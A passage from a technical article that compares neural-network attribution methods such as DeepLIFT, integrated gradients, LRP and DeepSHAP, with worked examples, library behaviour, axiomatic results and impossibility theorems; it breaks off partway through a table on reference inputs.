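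The table also shows a weakness of ε-LRP, which uses the ratio f(z)/z. A sigmoid outputs about 0.5 for inputs close to 0, so the ratio is about 50 at z = 0.01 and about −50 at z = −0.01, even though the sigmoid hardly changes between those points. Rescale with z⁰ = 0 gives a factor of 0.25 at both, close to the true slope. In tests on MNIST, ε-LRP concentrated its scores on a few pixels when the network used sigmoids or softplus functions (a smooth version of the ReLU), and Ancona and colleagues suspect that these large ratios were the cause. ReLU and tanh avoid this problem because they output 0 for an input of 0.

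### When the methods agree

In a linear model every slope is constant, so all four methods give each feature its coefficient times its value, provided that the reference is zero for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, which let users choose one. The Shapley value and occlusion, which sets one feature at a time to zero and records the change in the output, give the same result.

The table also shows why ε-LRP equals gradient times input in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. An active ReLU outputs its input, so f(z)/z and the slope are both 1. For an inactive ReLU, both are 0.

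If a ReLU network also has no biases and the reference is zero, DeepLIFT with Rescale and integrated gradients give those same scores. Every neuron has an activation of 0 on an all-zero input, so Rescale's ratio becomes f(z)/z. Scaling the input toward zero scales every weighted sum by the same factor, so no ReLU switches on or off along the way. The gradient therefore stays constant between the input and zero, and the average that integrated gradients takes equals the gradient at the input.

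Biases make DeepLIFT and integrated gradients differ from gradient times input. For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 12, both methods give x a score of 2 with a reference of 0, while gradient times input gives 12. Trained networks usually have biases, but if these are small compared with the weighted sums, few ReLUs will switch along the line from the reference to the input. This may help explain why researchers have found that DeepLIFT and integrated gradients behave much like gradient times input on deep ReLU networks.

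### Rescale and integrated gradients

For a single neuron, Rescale and integrated gradients give the same attributions. Suppose a neuron computes f(z), where z is a weighted sum of the features. As the input moves in a straight line from the reference, z moves at a constant rate from its reference value z⁰ to its actual value, so the average slope of f along the way is (f(z) − f(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰), which is Rescale's multiplier. DeepLIFT can therefore be described as integrated gradients applied one layer at a time, along a straight line from that layer's reference activations to its actual ones.

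In a deeper network the two can differ, because hidden activations do not change linearly when the input does. For example, the network y = ReLU(h + x₂ − 1), where h = ReLU(x₁ − 1), outputs 1 at the input (2, 1) and 0 at the reference (0, 0).

Under Rescale, the lower ReLU's input rises from −1 on the reference to 1 on the actual input, and its output rises from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is ½. The upper ReLU has the same input and output values as the lower one, so its multiplier is also ½. The score of x₁ is 2 · ½ · ½ = ½, and the score of x₂ is 1 · ½ = ½.

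Integrated gradients follows the line (2α, α). The lower ReLU activates at α = ½ and the upper one at α = ⅔, so y has a slope of 0 for both inputs over the first two thirds of the line and a slope of 1 over the last third. The scores are 2 · ⅓ = ⅔ for x₁ and 1 · ⅓ = ⅓ for x₂. Both methods satisfy completeness, but Rescale averages each ReLU's slope separately and then multiplies the averages, whereas integrated gradients multiplies the slopes at each point before averaging. This difference leads to Sundararajan and colleagues' objection that DeepLIFT can score equivalent networks differently.

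### Cost

The computation required ranges from a single backward pass to more than any computer could carry out. The counts below are for one prediction with n features.

| Method | Approximate computation |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input, ε-LRP | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| DeepLIFT, one reference | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass |
| Integrated gradients, one reference | 20 to 300 gradient calls |
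| DeepSHAP, N references | N times the cost of DeepLIFT |
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | n + 1 forward passes |
| Shapley value, one sampled order | n forward passes |
| Exact Shapley value | 2ⁿ forward passes |

The figure of 20 to 300 comes from Sundararajan and colleagues. They point out that a 100-by-100-pixel image has 10,000 features, so switching them in even one order takes 10,000 evaluations of the network. Many of the half-switched images would also look unlike anything in the training data, which they suspect could distort the scores. With 10 features, though, the exact Shapley value takes only 1,024 evaluations.

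The number of steps in integrated gradients matters most when the output changes over a short stretch of the line. For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.1, the slope is 0 for the first 99% of the way from zero. If a program divides the line into 20 equal steps and takes the gradient in the middle of each, the last gradient is at x = 9.85, so x scores 0. With 300 steps, three of the gradients fall where the slope is 1, and x scores 0.101, close to the correct 0.1. Users can detect the error by checking completeness and reduce it by adding steps.

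Computation time matters more with several references. The documentation for SHAP, the library that provides DeepSHAP under the name DeepExplainer, recommends using 100 or 1,000 references, not the whole training set. The random error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of references, so going from 100 to 1,000 makes it about three times smaller but takes ten times the computation. With 100 references, DeepSHAP needs 100 backward passes, while integrated gradients at 100 steps per reference needs about 10,000. Kundaje Lab therefore considers DeepLIFT's speed most useful when there are many references per input.

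Chen and colleagues measured the speed difference on chains of models, in which one model's output is another's input. They extended Rescale to divide each model's share of the score among its inputs, whether the model is a neural network, a decision tree or a linear model. In one test, a convolutional network extracted features from MNIST digits and a set of decision trees used them to recognize zeros. They compared DeepSHAP with KernelSHAP, LIME and IME, three black-box methods that only query the model. DeepSHAP was about ten times as fast as KernelSHAP, the fastest of the three. Removing the 10% of pixels that DeepSHAP scored highest or lowest changed the prediction more than removing those chosen by KernelSHAP or LIME, and about as much as removing those chosen by IME.

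The speed comparison depends on the number of samples. Each black-box method drew 100,000, and fewer would have been faster but noisier. DeepSHAP also has an advantage when the models belong to different companies. In the paper's lending example, a bank's risk model takes in a fraud score and a credit score from other companies. Black-box methods need access to the whole chain of models, but with DeepSHAP each company can run its own part of the backward pass without revealing its model, provided that they all use the same references.

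### The Sensitivity-n experiment

In 2017, Ancona and colleagues ran an early experiment on how closely the methods agree in trained networks, using a property called Sensitivity-n. A method has this property if, for every group of n features, their scores add up to the drop in the output when all n are set to zero. Completeness with a zero reference is the case where n is the total number of features, and occlusion satisfies the case n = 1 by construction.

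No attribution method can satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n unless the model is linear. For the minimum function at (3, 1), setting either or both inputs to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. Sensitivity-1 therefore requires a score of 1 for each input, but Sensitivity-2 requires the scores to sum to 1. The scores cannot meet both requirements because one number per feature is not enough to describe how the inputs interact.

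The researchers therefore measured how nearly each method satisfied the property. For each input and each value of n, they drew 100 random groups of n features and calculated the correlation between a group's total score and the change in the output when they set the group to zero. They varied n from 1 to about 80% of the features and averaged the correlations over about 1,000 inputs per dataset. The networks included:

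- dense and convolutional networks for MNIST, each with four different activation functions
- a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs
- Inception V3, a much larger image classifier
- a dense network and an LSTM that classified film reviews from the IMDB website as positive or negative

DeepLIFT with Rescale closely matched integrated gradients on every network except the LSTM, so the researchers called it a good, faster approximation. The Kundaje Lab reports the same from its own experience. On the dense network for film reviews, all the methods agreed, and the correlation was near its maximum at almost every n. That network evidently behaved almost like a linear model, with each word adding its effect independently. On Inception V3, none of the gradient-based methods predicted the sign of the effects well.

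Occlusion did best for small groups and got steadily worse as the groups grew. An MNIST image of a zero shows why. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of the digit, and occlusion did not. Removing pixels in order of their occlusion scores changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, following the integrated gradients order changed it more. The empty pixels in the middle have little effect on the output individually but do affect it together.

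These results are useful but limited. Correlation ignores scale, so a method whose scores were all double the correct values would have done just as well. The MNIST pixels ran from −1 for the background to 1 for the pen stroke, so setting a pixel to zero turned it gray instead of erasing it. Apart from Inception V3, the networks were small, with none of the attention layers that later became standard for text.

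### Products of activations

DeepLIFT failed on the LSTM because Ancona and colleagues had used ordinary gradients for its gates, which breaks completeness. They illustrate the problem with the function

F = ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂)

At the input (2, 1) both ReLUs output 1, so F is 1. At the reference (0, 0) both output 0, so F is 0. The first ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, so its Rescale multiplier is ½. The second ReLU's multiplier is 1. The ordinary gradient of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor, which is 1 in both cases. The scores are therefore 2 · ½ · 1 = 1 for x₁ and 1 · 1 · 1 = 1 for x₂. They add up to 2, although F rose by only 1.

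Integrated gradients follows the line (2α, α). The first ReLU activates at α = ½, after which the slope for x₁ is α and the slope for x₂ is 2α − 1. These slopes average 0.375 and 0.25 over the whole line, so x₁ scores 2 · 0.375 = 0.75 and x₂ scores 0.25. The symmetric product rule from the 2016 DeepLIFT preprint gives each ReLU a multiplier of ½ instead of the gradient of 1.

| Treatment of the product | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Total |
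|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale with ordinary gradients at the product | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rescale with the symmetric rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Only the first row violates completeness, so the LSTM result is evidence against only one implementation of DeepLIFT. LRP needs a special rule for products too. Ancona and colleagues mention earlier work in which such a rule produced interesting results on LSTMs, though the rule doesn't fit the simple scheme of replacing slopes and needs custom code.

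### Attention and layer normalization

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, multiply activations together in every layer. An attention layer computes a score for each pair of tokens (words or parts of words), and a softmax turns each token's scores into weights that add up to 1. The layer then multiplies each token's value vector by its weight and adds up the results. Both the weights and the values depend on the input, like the two factors multiplied in an LSTM gate.

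The symmetric rule handles them without any loss, and Captum's matrix version of it covers both the scores and the weighted values.

The softmax is harder to handle because programs subtract the largest score from all the scores before taking exponentials, to avoid very large numbers. This doesn't affect the weights, but it can affect the attributions. Suppose two tokens have scores of (0, 0) on the reference and (1, 3) on the actual input. The first token's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.119 because the second score rose more than the first. After the subtraction, the reference scores are (0, 0) and the actual scores are (−2, 0), so the second score appears not to have changed.

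Captum's current code breaks softmax into this subtraction, the exponentials, their sum and a division, and applies a DeepLIFT rule to each nonlinear step. In this example, its rules assign the entire drop of 0.381 to the first score and nothing to the second. Integrated gradients assigns +0.190 to the first score and −0.571 to the second. Those signs make more sense, because raising the first score raises the first token's weight and raising the second lowers it. Both sets of attributions sum to −0.381, so both would pass a completeness check. In an older copy of SHAP's TensorFlow code, *deep_tf.py* uses the same decomposition as Captum. The developers write in a comment that they avoid the subtraction "since that might mess up the attributions", but the code below the comment performs it and then rescales the result.

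Layer normalization, another standard part of transformers, subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. Captum has no rule for PyTorch's built-in version, so it uses ordinary gradients instead. For example, suppose a layer has two activations that are (3, 1) on the reference and (1, 3) on the actual input. Both pairs have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so the normalized pairs are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the second output rises by 2. But with only two activations, the normalized values depend only on which activation is larger. Small changes therefore have no effect, so the gradient is zero and neither activation gets any credit for the rise.

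Here the completeness check does detect the problem, since the scores add up to 0 but the output changed by 2. If the model's author writes the normalization out in basic operations that Captum recognizes, such as squares, reciprocal square roots and products, each activation scores 1 and the gap disappears. Captum lacks a rule for PyTorch's fused attention function, which computes a whole attention step in one call, so a user must also write out the attention layer.

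Captum may also pair activations incorrectly. It runs the actual inputs and the references together in one batch and treats the first half of each array as belonging to the actual inputs and the second half to the references. For functions and products, it checks only that the array's first dimension is even and that gradients flow through the array. If token position is the first dimension of a model's arrays, Captum could compare the first half of a sentence with the second half.

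Integrated gradients avoids these problems because it needs only ordinary gradients of the whole network, which every framework computes correctly. That makes it the safer choice for a transformer, unless someone has checked the DeepLIFT rule for each operation in the model.

### What each package supports

The same method name can stand for different calculations in different packages:

| Package | Framework | DeepLIFT rules | Products of activations |
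|---|---|---|---|
| Kundaje Lab | Keras 2, TensorFlow 1 | Rescale, RevealCancel | Not among the listed layers |
| DeepExplain | TensorFlow 1 | Rescale | Ordinary gradients |
| SHAP's DeepExplainer | TensorFlow, PyTorch | Rescale | Symmetric rule in the TensorFlow code |
| Captum | PyTorch | Rescale | Symmetric rule |

The Kundaje Lab's package converts models made of dense layers, one- and two-dimensional convolutions, and a few activation functions, including ReLU and sigmoid. It also computes gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, which makes it easy to compare methods on models it can load. DeepExplain offers ε-LRP, occlusion-style methods and integrated gradients alongside Rescale, but it needs TensorFlow 1. A proposed update for TensorFlow 2 works only if the user turns off eager execution, which is on by default in that version.

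SHAP is still in active development, and its *Release notes* list version 0.52.0 in May 2026. Its PyTorch code identifies layers by type and warns about any it does not recognize. In the forum thread *Problem with Shap Deep Explainer in fastai model*, a user who applied it to an image classifier got such warnings for two layers, Flatten and AdaptiveMaxPool2d. The Flatten warning is harmless, because flattening only rearranges numbers and its ordinary gradient is exact. But AdaptiveMaxPool2d takes maxima, so an ordinary gradient can assign the wrong total. SHAP (2025) added Flatten to the supported layers in October of that year.

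Captum cannot access the operations inside PyTorch's built-in LSTM, so users have to build their own from separate operations. It also stops with an error if a network reuses the same activation layer object, which is common in hand-written models. Creating a separate object for each use fixes this.

SHAP is stricter about completeness than Captum, which returns the gap (its "convergence delta") only on request. In the older TensorFlow code, SHAP stops with an error if the sum of the scores differs from the output difference by 0.01 or more. The error message lists rounding and an unsupported operation as possible causes. SHAP's *Releases* show that version 0.43.0 added this check to the PyTorch code and turned it on by default, so users of earlier versions had to run it themselves.

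A fixed limit of 0.01 on the gap between the summed attributions and the output difference does not suit every output. A gap of that size is a third of the change when a probability moves from 0.50 to 0.53, but it is negligible when a logit moves by 50. Dividing the gap by the output difference better shows how much of the explanation is missing. The remedy depends on the method. In integrated gradients, the gap usually comes from too few steps and shrinks as the user adds more. In DeepLIFT, a gap caused by an unsupported operation remains until someone supplies a rule for that operation or rewrites the layer.

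### Matching the method to the network

DeepLIFT with Rescale is a reasonable default for dense and convolutional networks that use ReLU or tanh, especially with large datasets or many references. Captum's documentation recommends it over integrated gradients for large datasets because it is faster. ε-LRP adds little on ReLU networks, where it only reproduces gradient times input. If features cancel each other out or work only in combination, RevealCancel or a Shapley method is more likely to credit all of them.

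The choice of package can also depend on the number of inputs and references. According to Kundaje Lab, SHAP processes all the references for one input together, which is efficient with many references but slow with many inputs and a single reference. DeepExplain instead applies one reference to a whole batch of inputs. Kundaje Lab recommends SHAP for networks with gates or attention, and when the references have to vary with the input, as shuffled DNA sequences do.

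DeepSHAP only approximates Shapley values and does not guarantee all the properties of exact ones. Chen and colleagues suggest using their method DeepSHAP to debug models and find leads that deserve closer study. For high-stakes decisions, they consider it more appropriate to run a method with such guarantees to completion or to use a model simple enough to interpret directly. They add that neither may be possible in practice, for example when several companies own parts of a credit model.

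## What the axioms guarantee and what they do not

Completeness fixes the total of the scores but not how a method divides it among the features. To justify preferring one division to another, Sundararajan and colleagues listed properties, called axioms, that an attribution method should have on every network. They had considered empirical tests, such as altering the highest-scored pixels and measuring the drop in the prediction, but no test they could think of could distinguish a flaw in the attribution method from a flaw in the model or the effect of an unnatural test image.

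### The axioms

- Sensitivity(a): if the input differs from the reference in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature has a nonzero score. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, so x must not score 0.
- Sensitivity(b), or the dummy axiom: a feature that never affects the output scores zero. If F(x₁, x₂) = x₁², then x₂ scores 0.
- Implementation invariance: networks with the same output on every input give the same scores. A network that computes 2x must agree with one that computes x + x.
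- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of networks are the weighted sum of their scores. If a detector averages two networks that give a feature scores of 4 and 2, the feature scores 3.
- Completeness, as defined earlier: if the output is 0.2 on the reference and 0.9 on the input, the scores add up to 0.7.
- Symmetry: two features score the same if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the reference. In σ(x₁ + x₂), where both features rise from 0 to 1, the scores must be equal.

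The table assumes that the gradients exist where a method needs them and that DeepLIFT has a rule for every operation.

| Axiom | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Shapley value | DeepLIFT with Rescale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity(a) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitivity(b) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Implementation invariance | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Linearity | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the networks join only at the output |
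| Completeness | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

On ReLU networks, ε-LRP is equivalent to gradient times input, so it belongs in that column. The ε-rule fails sensitivity because it gives x a score of 0 in the first example above. This contradicts Sundararajan and colleagues, who write that LRP, like DeepLIFT, deals with sensitivity by using a baseline.

They also treat completeness as a stronger form of sensitivity(a). Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) that this is true for integrated gradients, which always gives an unchanged feature a score of zero, but not for every method. For example, a method that always assigned the whole difference in output to x₁ would satisfy completeness but fail sensitivity(a) when only x₂ had changed.

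### Two networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance with two small networks:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks differ only in whether they subtract 1 before or after the first ReLU. If x₁ is at least 1, the order makes no difference. If x₁ is below 1, the last ReLU receives zero or less in both networks, so both output 0. The two networks therefore give the same output for every input. At (3, 1) both output 1, and at the reference (0, 0) both output 0.

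Integrated gradients follows the line (3α, α). In both networks the last ReLU becomes active at α = ½, after which the slopes are 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. The slopes average ½ and −½ over the whole line, so both networks give scores of 3 · ½ = 1.5 and 1 · (−½) = −0.5.

DeepLIFT with Rescale goes through the layers:

| Quantity | Network f | Network g |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier of the ReLU on x₁ | 3/3 = 1 | 2/3 |
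| Input to the last ReLU, reference to actual | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Multiplier of the last ReLU | 1/2 | 1/1 = 1 |
| Score of x₁ | 3 · 1 · ½ = 1.5 | 3 · ⅔ · 1 = 2 |
| Score of x₂ | 1 · (−1) · ½ = −0.5 | 1 · (−1) · 1 = −1 |

The scores differ because f and g apply the threshold of 1 at different points. In f, the terms 3 and −1 reach the last ReLU together. They raise its input from −1 to 1, but its output rises only from 0 to 1. Rescale uses a single multiplier for the neuron, so it halves both terms. In g, the threshold applies to x₁ before x₂ is subtracted, so it reduces the 3 to 2 and leaves the −1 unchanged.

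A gradient can't differ in this way, because the slope of the output with respect to x₁ is a property of the function, and a layer-by-layer calculation with the chain rule gives that slope whatever the layers are. DeepLIFT's chain rule for multipliers is a definition, chosen so that the contributions add up to the correct total. When x₁ and x₂ both change by a finite amount, the function alone doesn't determine how much of the change in the output belongs to x₁, so DeepLIFT's attribution depends on where the two inputs meet in the network.

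Sundararajan and colleagues put this more simply, saying that ratios of finite differences do not multiply the way derivatives do. But those ratios do multiply correctly in a chain with one value at each step, and the problem arises only where several changing inputs meet. For example, if x rises by 2, h by 6 and y by 3 in a chain from x to h to y, then (6/2) · (3/6) = 3/2, which is the ratio for the whole chain.

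Because of this disagreement, Rescale also violates the dummy and symmetry axioms. A network that computes f − g outputs 0 on every input, so neither feature affects the output, yet Rescale gives them scores of −0.5 and 0.5 at (3, 1). The symmetry violation appears in the saturated network 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂), which computes the same function as 1 − ReLU(ReLU(1 − i₁) − i₂) when both inputs are nonnegative. At (2, 2), Rescale scores both inputs ½ in the first network but ⅓ and ⅔ in the second.

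RevealCancel, which was not in the 2016 version of DeepLIFT, happens to give (1.5, −0.5) for both f and g, as does the Shapley value. RevealCancel still depends on the network's internal structure, so it has no general guarantee either.

### The uniqueness argument for integrated gradients

Many methods satisfy both sensitivity and implementation invariance, so Sundararajan and colleagues needed a further argument for the straight line. They considered path methods, which move the input from the reference to its actual value along some path γ and add up the slopes on the way:

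scoreᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(t))/∂xᵢ · γᵢ′(t) dt

Here γᵢ′(t) is the rate at which feature i changes at time t. Integrated gradients is the path method with a straight path. The choice of path affects the scores even for F = x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1). Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, show that with x₁ on the horizontal axis, the score of x₁ is the area under the path and the score of x₂ is the area above it. The straight path gives each feature ½. A path that changes x₁ first and then x₂ gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂.

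Sundararajan and colleagues then claimed that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, the dummy axiom, linearity and completeness. They took this from a 2004 theorem by the economist Eric Friedman about dividing the cost of a shared project. They also claimed that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. For any path on which xᵢ is ahead of xⱼ for a stretch, they could construct a symmetric function that changes only during that stretch, so the two features would receive different scores.

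"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" acknowledges that a method that averages over several paths can also satisfy all the axioms. The Shapley value does this by averaging over the n! paths that switch one of the n features at a time. The paper sets this approach aside mainly because it requires so much computation.

### What was wrong with it

Both claims are false as stated. Lerma and Lucas found that symmetry restricts the path only when two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the reference. They constructed a path that satisfies the axiom but is straight in those cases and curved in others. They call their example artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines, which remain the simplest choice.

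Lerma and Lucas also found a gap in the proof of completeness. The original proof requires only that the network's function be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase meets that condition, since it climbs continuously from 0 to 1 with a slope of zero almost everywhere, but its integrated gradients would total 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas repaired the proof by requiring the function to have a bounded rate of change and to be differentiable at almost every point of the path. Ordinary ReLU networks meet the first condition but can fail the second. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has no partial derivatives anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the values that software returns there depend on its convention for ties.

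Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the claim about path methods fails too. Friedman's theorem assumes that a larger demand never lowers the cost and that nobody pays a negative share. A neural network's output can fall when an input increases, and attribution scores can be negative, so the theorem doesn't carry over.

Their counterexample uses F = x₁x₂ with the reference (0, 0) and the input (1, 0). The output is 0 at both points. The path detours through (0, 1) and (1, 1). On the first leg, x₁ is 0 and the output stays at 0. On the second, x₁ rises while x₂ is 1, which gives x₁ a score of 1. On the third, x₂ falls back to 0, which gives x₂ a score of −1 even though it has the same value in the input and the reference. The scores (1, −1) satisfy completeness, and the method also satisfies the other three axioms. No average of paths that move each feature in only one direction could produce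 the −1, because F never falls when either feature rises.

Their paper left open whether every method that satisfies the four axioms is at least an average of some paths, including paths with detours. The same misuse of cost-sharing theorems also invalidated two later uniqueness claims, both from papers that Sundararajan co-wrote. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still repeats the original claim, citing the 2017 theorem as proof that only the straight path satisfies symmetry for every function.

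### The new characterizations

Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the path claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no feature have a negative score if moving any feature from its reference value toward its actual value never lowers the output, which rules out the detour. The only attribution methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom are averages over paths on which no feature reverses direction. They proved this for smooth functions and extended it to networks with ReLUs and maxima, provided the paths don't run along the kinks.

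That family still contains both integrated gradients and the Shapley value. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, found four sets of conditions that single out integrated gradients:

- Among methods that use a single path without detours, symmetry and affine scale invariance are enough. Affine scale invariance means that a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leaves the scores alone.
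- Among all methods with a reference input, linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity and affine scale invariance are enough if the method also satisfies proportionality. This axiom covers functions that depend only on the sum of the features. With a reference of zero, each feature's score must then be proportional to its value.
- Completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom are enough for smooth functions if the method also satisfies symmetric monotonicity. If the output is at least as steep in one feature as in another everywhere between the reference and the input, the steeper feature must score at least as much per unit of change. ReLU networks need a slightly stronger version.
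- For smooth functions that equal their Taylor series, it is enough to fix the scores for products of powers and require that the scores for better and better Taylor approximations converge to those for the function itself. The rule for products is to divide the score in proportion to the exponents.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value treat exponents differently. For x₁³x₂ at (2, 2) with a reference of zero, the output is 16. Integrated gradients gives 12 to x₁ and 4 to x₂, because x₁ appears three times in the product and x₂ once. The Shapley value gives 8 to each, because the product is zero if either input is zero.

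So uniqueness depends on accepting one of these extra conditions. Proportionality makes obvious sense for investors who pool their money, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it is less natural for the features of a model. They doubt that a single best attribution method exists and suggest using the distinctive axioms to decide where integrated gradients is appropriate.

### Does the violation matter for a fixed network?

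*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018), by DeepLIFT's developers, acknowledges that DeepLIFT may not always be preferable because it lacks implementation invariance. They defend the method on its speed and accuracy. They scored the hidden neurons of their MNIST network, reset the 10% that had moved furthest from their reference activations to those activations, and compared the change in the output with the sum of the neurons' scores.

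In the second convolutional layer, the average error was 146 for DeepLIFT with RevealCancel in the dense layers and 256 for integrated gradients. In the first convolutional layer, the errors were 422 and 458, respectively. DeepLIFT took 15 seconds and integrated gradients took 564 seconds with 10 steps, although the researchers note that better batching would have narrowed the gap. With Rescale alone, DeepLIFT's errors were within 1% of those of integrated gradients, so the gain in accuracy came from RevealCancel, and Rescale's only advantage over integrated gradients was speed.

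An analyst who explains the alerts of one deployed detector never compares f with g. The network is fixed, so DeepLIFT gives the same scores each time for the same input and reference. Because of the violation, though, part of each score reflects how the network happens to calculate its output. In the example, the scores keep their signs and order but their sizes change by 0.5, so small differences between features deserve little weight. The violation also becomes a practical problem when an engineer rewrites or merges layers without changing the model's output, since the scores may then change for no reason a user could observe.

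Sundararajan and colleagues worried that training could reach the same function with different weights and that the attributions would then differ. In practice, retrained networks rarely compute exactly the same function. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, found a correlation of only 0.52 between attribution maps from models trained with different random seeds, and cited implementation invariance as a reason to expect closer agreement. But the axiom doesn't apply to such models, because similar accuracy on a test set doesn't make them functionally equivalent. Integrated gradients can also differ between them, and that difference is correct if the models rely on different features.

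### What the axioms leave open

The axioms give a user no basis for choosing a reference input, because integrated gradients satisfies all of them whether the reference is a black image, a white image or random noise.

Sensitivity(a) also applies only when the input differs from the reference in a single feature, and real inputs usually differ in hundreds or thousands. When two or more features differ, an input that matters can score zero. For example, integrated gradients gives a score of zero to the larger input to the minimum function.

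The axioms also do not require similar inputs to have similar scores. For max(x₁, x₂) with a reference of (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns the whole output to x₁ at (1, 0.99) and to x₂ at (0.99, 1). Lundstrom and colleagues proved that such jumps can occur in networks with ReLUs or maxima. If the gradient changes at a bounded rate, the scores also change at a bounded rate.

A high score also doesn't show that a feature is statistically associated with the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which have no such association but help a model cancel noise in another feature. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus background noise and x₂ is the noise alone. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly, and integrated gradients, LRP and Shapley values all give x₂ a nonzero score although it is unrelated to the signal. The score correctly describes the model, which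 does use x₂, but an analyst would be mistaken to take x₂ for a sign of malware.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proved that two inferences users often make from scores are not valid in general: that raising a feature with a positive score would raise the output, and that a feature with a score of zero makes no difference.

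They consider a user who wants to know how the output behaves when one feature moves a distance of up to δ from its actual value. The user has two hypotheses, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls", and chooses between them from the attribution alone. The theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity here needs to hold only for models that add up separate functions of each feature. The theorem makes two further assumptions:

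- The feature can take values beyond the δ-neighbourhood, and the reference lies at least partly out there. If there is one reference input, its value for the feature must be more than δ away from the actual one.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

Under these assumptions, no rule for using the scores to choose between two hypotheses is guaranteed to beat random guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues judge each rule by the models on which it does worst. By that measure, its rates of correctly accepting each hypothesis add up to at most 100%. A coin flip reaches that total, with 50% for each.

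The proof works by changing the model away from the input. Take one feature with a reference of 0 and an actual value of 1. Model A outputs x. Model B outputs 1.5x up to x = 0.8 and 2 − x after that. Both output 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, so completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But within δ = 0.1 of the input, raising the feature raises the output of A and lowers the output of B. Models that behave the same near the input can also get different scores. If a third model matches A near x = 1 but outputs 5 at x = 0, the feature's score is 1 − 5 = −4. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any local behaviour and any score, some model has both.

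The theorem does not refer to DeepLIFT, whose scores depend on more than the function the network computes. But this example needs only completeness, which DeepLIFT satisfies, so DeepLIFT would also give A and B the same score.

For a sufficiently small δ, the plain gradient always distinguishes models that respond to a feature from models that hardly do. Methods that are complete and linear still have no such guarantee, because their scores depend on the distant reference. Over larger distances, the gradient can fail too.

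A worst case might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average cases. They proved that, for a simple family of one-feature polynomials with a random coefficient, the score and the slope differ in sign for between a quarter and a half of the models. They then trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets and varied single features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases, both when used to decide whether to raise or lower a feature and when used to find features the output was sensitive to. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

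The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns what a user can infer from scores that satisfy the axioms. Surveys sometimes describe it differently, as when Sarpong and Commey write that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorem doesn't prove this, and integrated gradients satisfies every axiom in the table above. Users can still draw on what they know about the model. If it is linear, for instance, all the common methods recover its behaviour. The theorem doesn't make the scores wrong as a division of the difference between two outputs.

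### Querying the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define a concrete question, then answer it by running the model on altered inputs. For example, to find out whether a network relies on a watermark in an X-ray, a user can vary the watermark's pixels and see whether the output changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes if the output can't change faster than the input. Suppose a user wants to know whether a 5% change in the pixels can move the output by more than 1%. For a watermark of 10 pixels, testing about 20,000 random variations detects such an effect more than 90% of the time and never reports one that isn't there. For a single feature, the same formula gives a 92% detection rate after five runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so the approach suits narrow questions. More efficient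 search methods exist, but Bilodeau and colleagues say it is unclear which questions those methods provably work for.

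## Choosing the reference input

The axioms don't specify a reference input, so the user has to choose one, and the choice can change the size, order and sign of the scores. Shrikumar and colleagues ask what the user wants to measure differences against. Kundaje Lab's rule for turning the answer into an input is to keep the properties that don't matter to the question and scramble those that do. For example, to find which patterns in a DNA sequence attract a protein, a user would keep the overall mix of letters and change their order.

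A linear model isolates the effect of the reference. As in the earlier investment example, each feature scores its coefficient times its difference from the reference value. For y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ at the input (1, 1), where y is 5, three references give:

| Reference | Output on the reference | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
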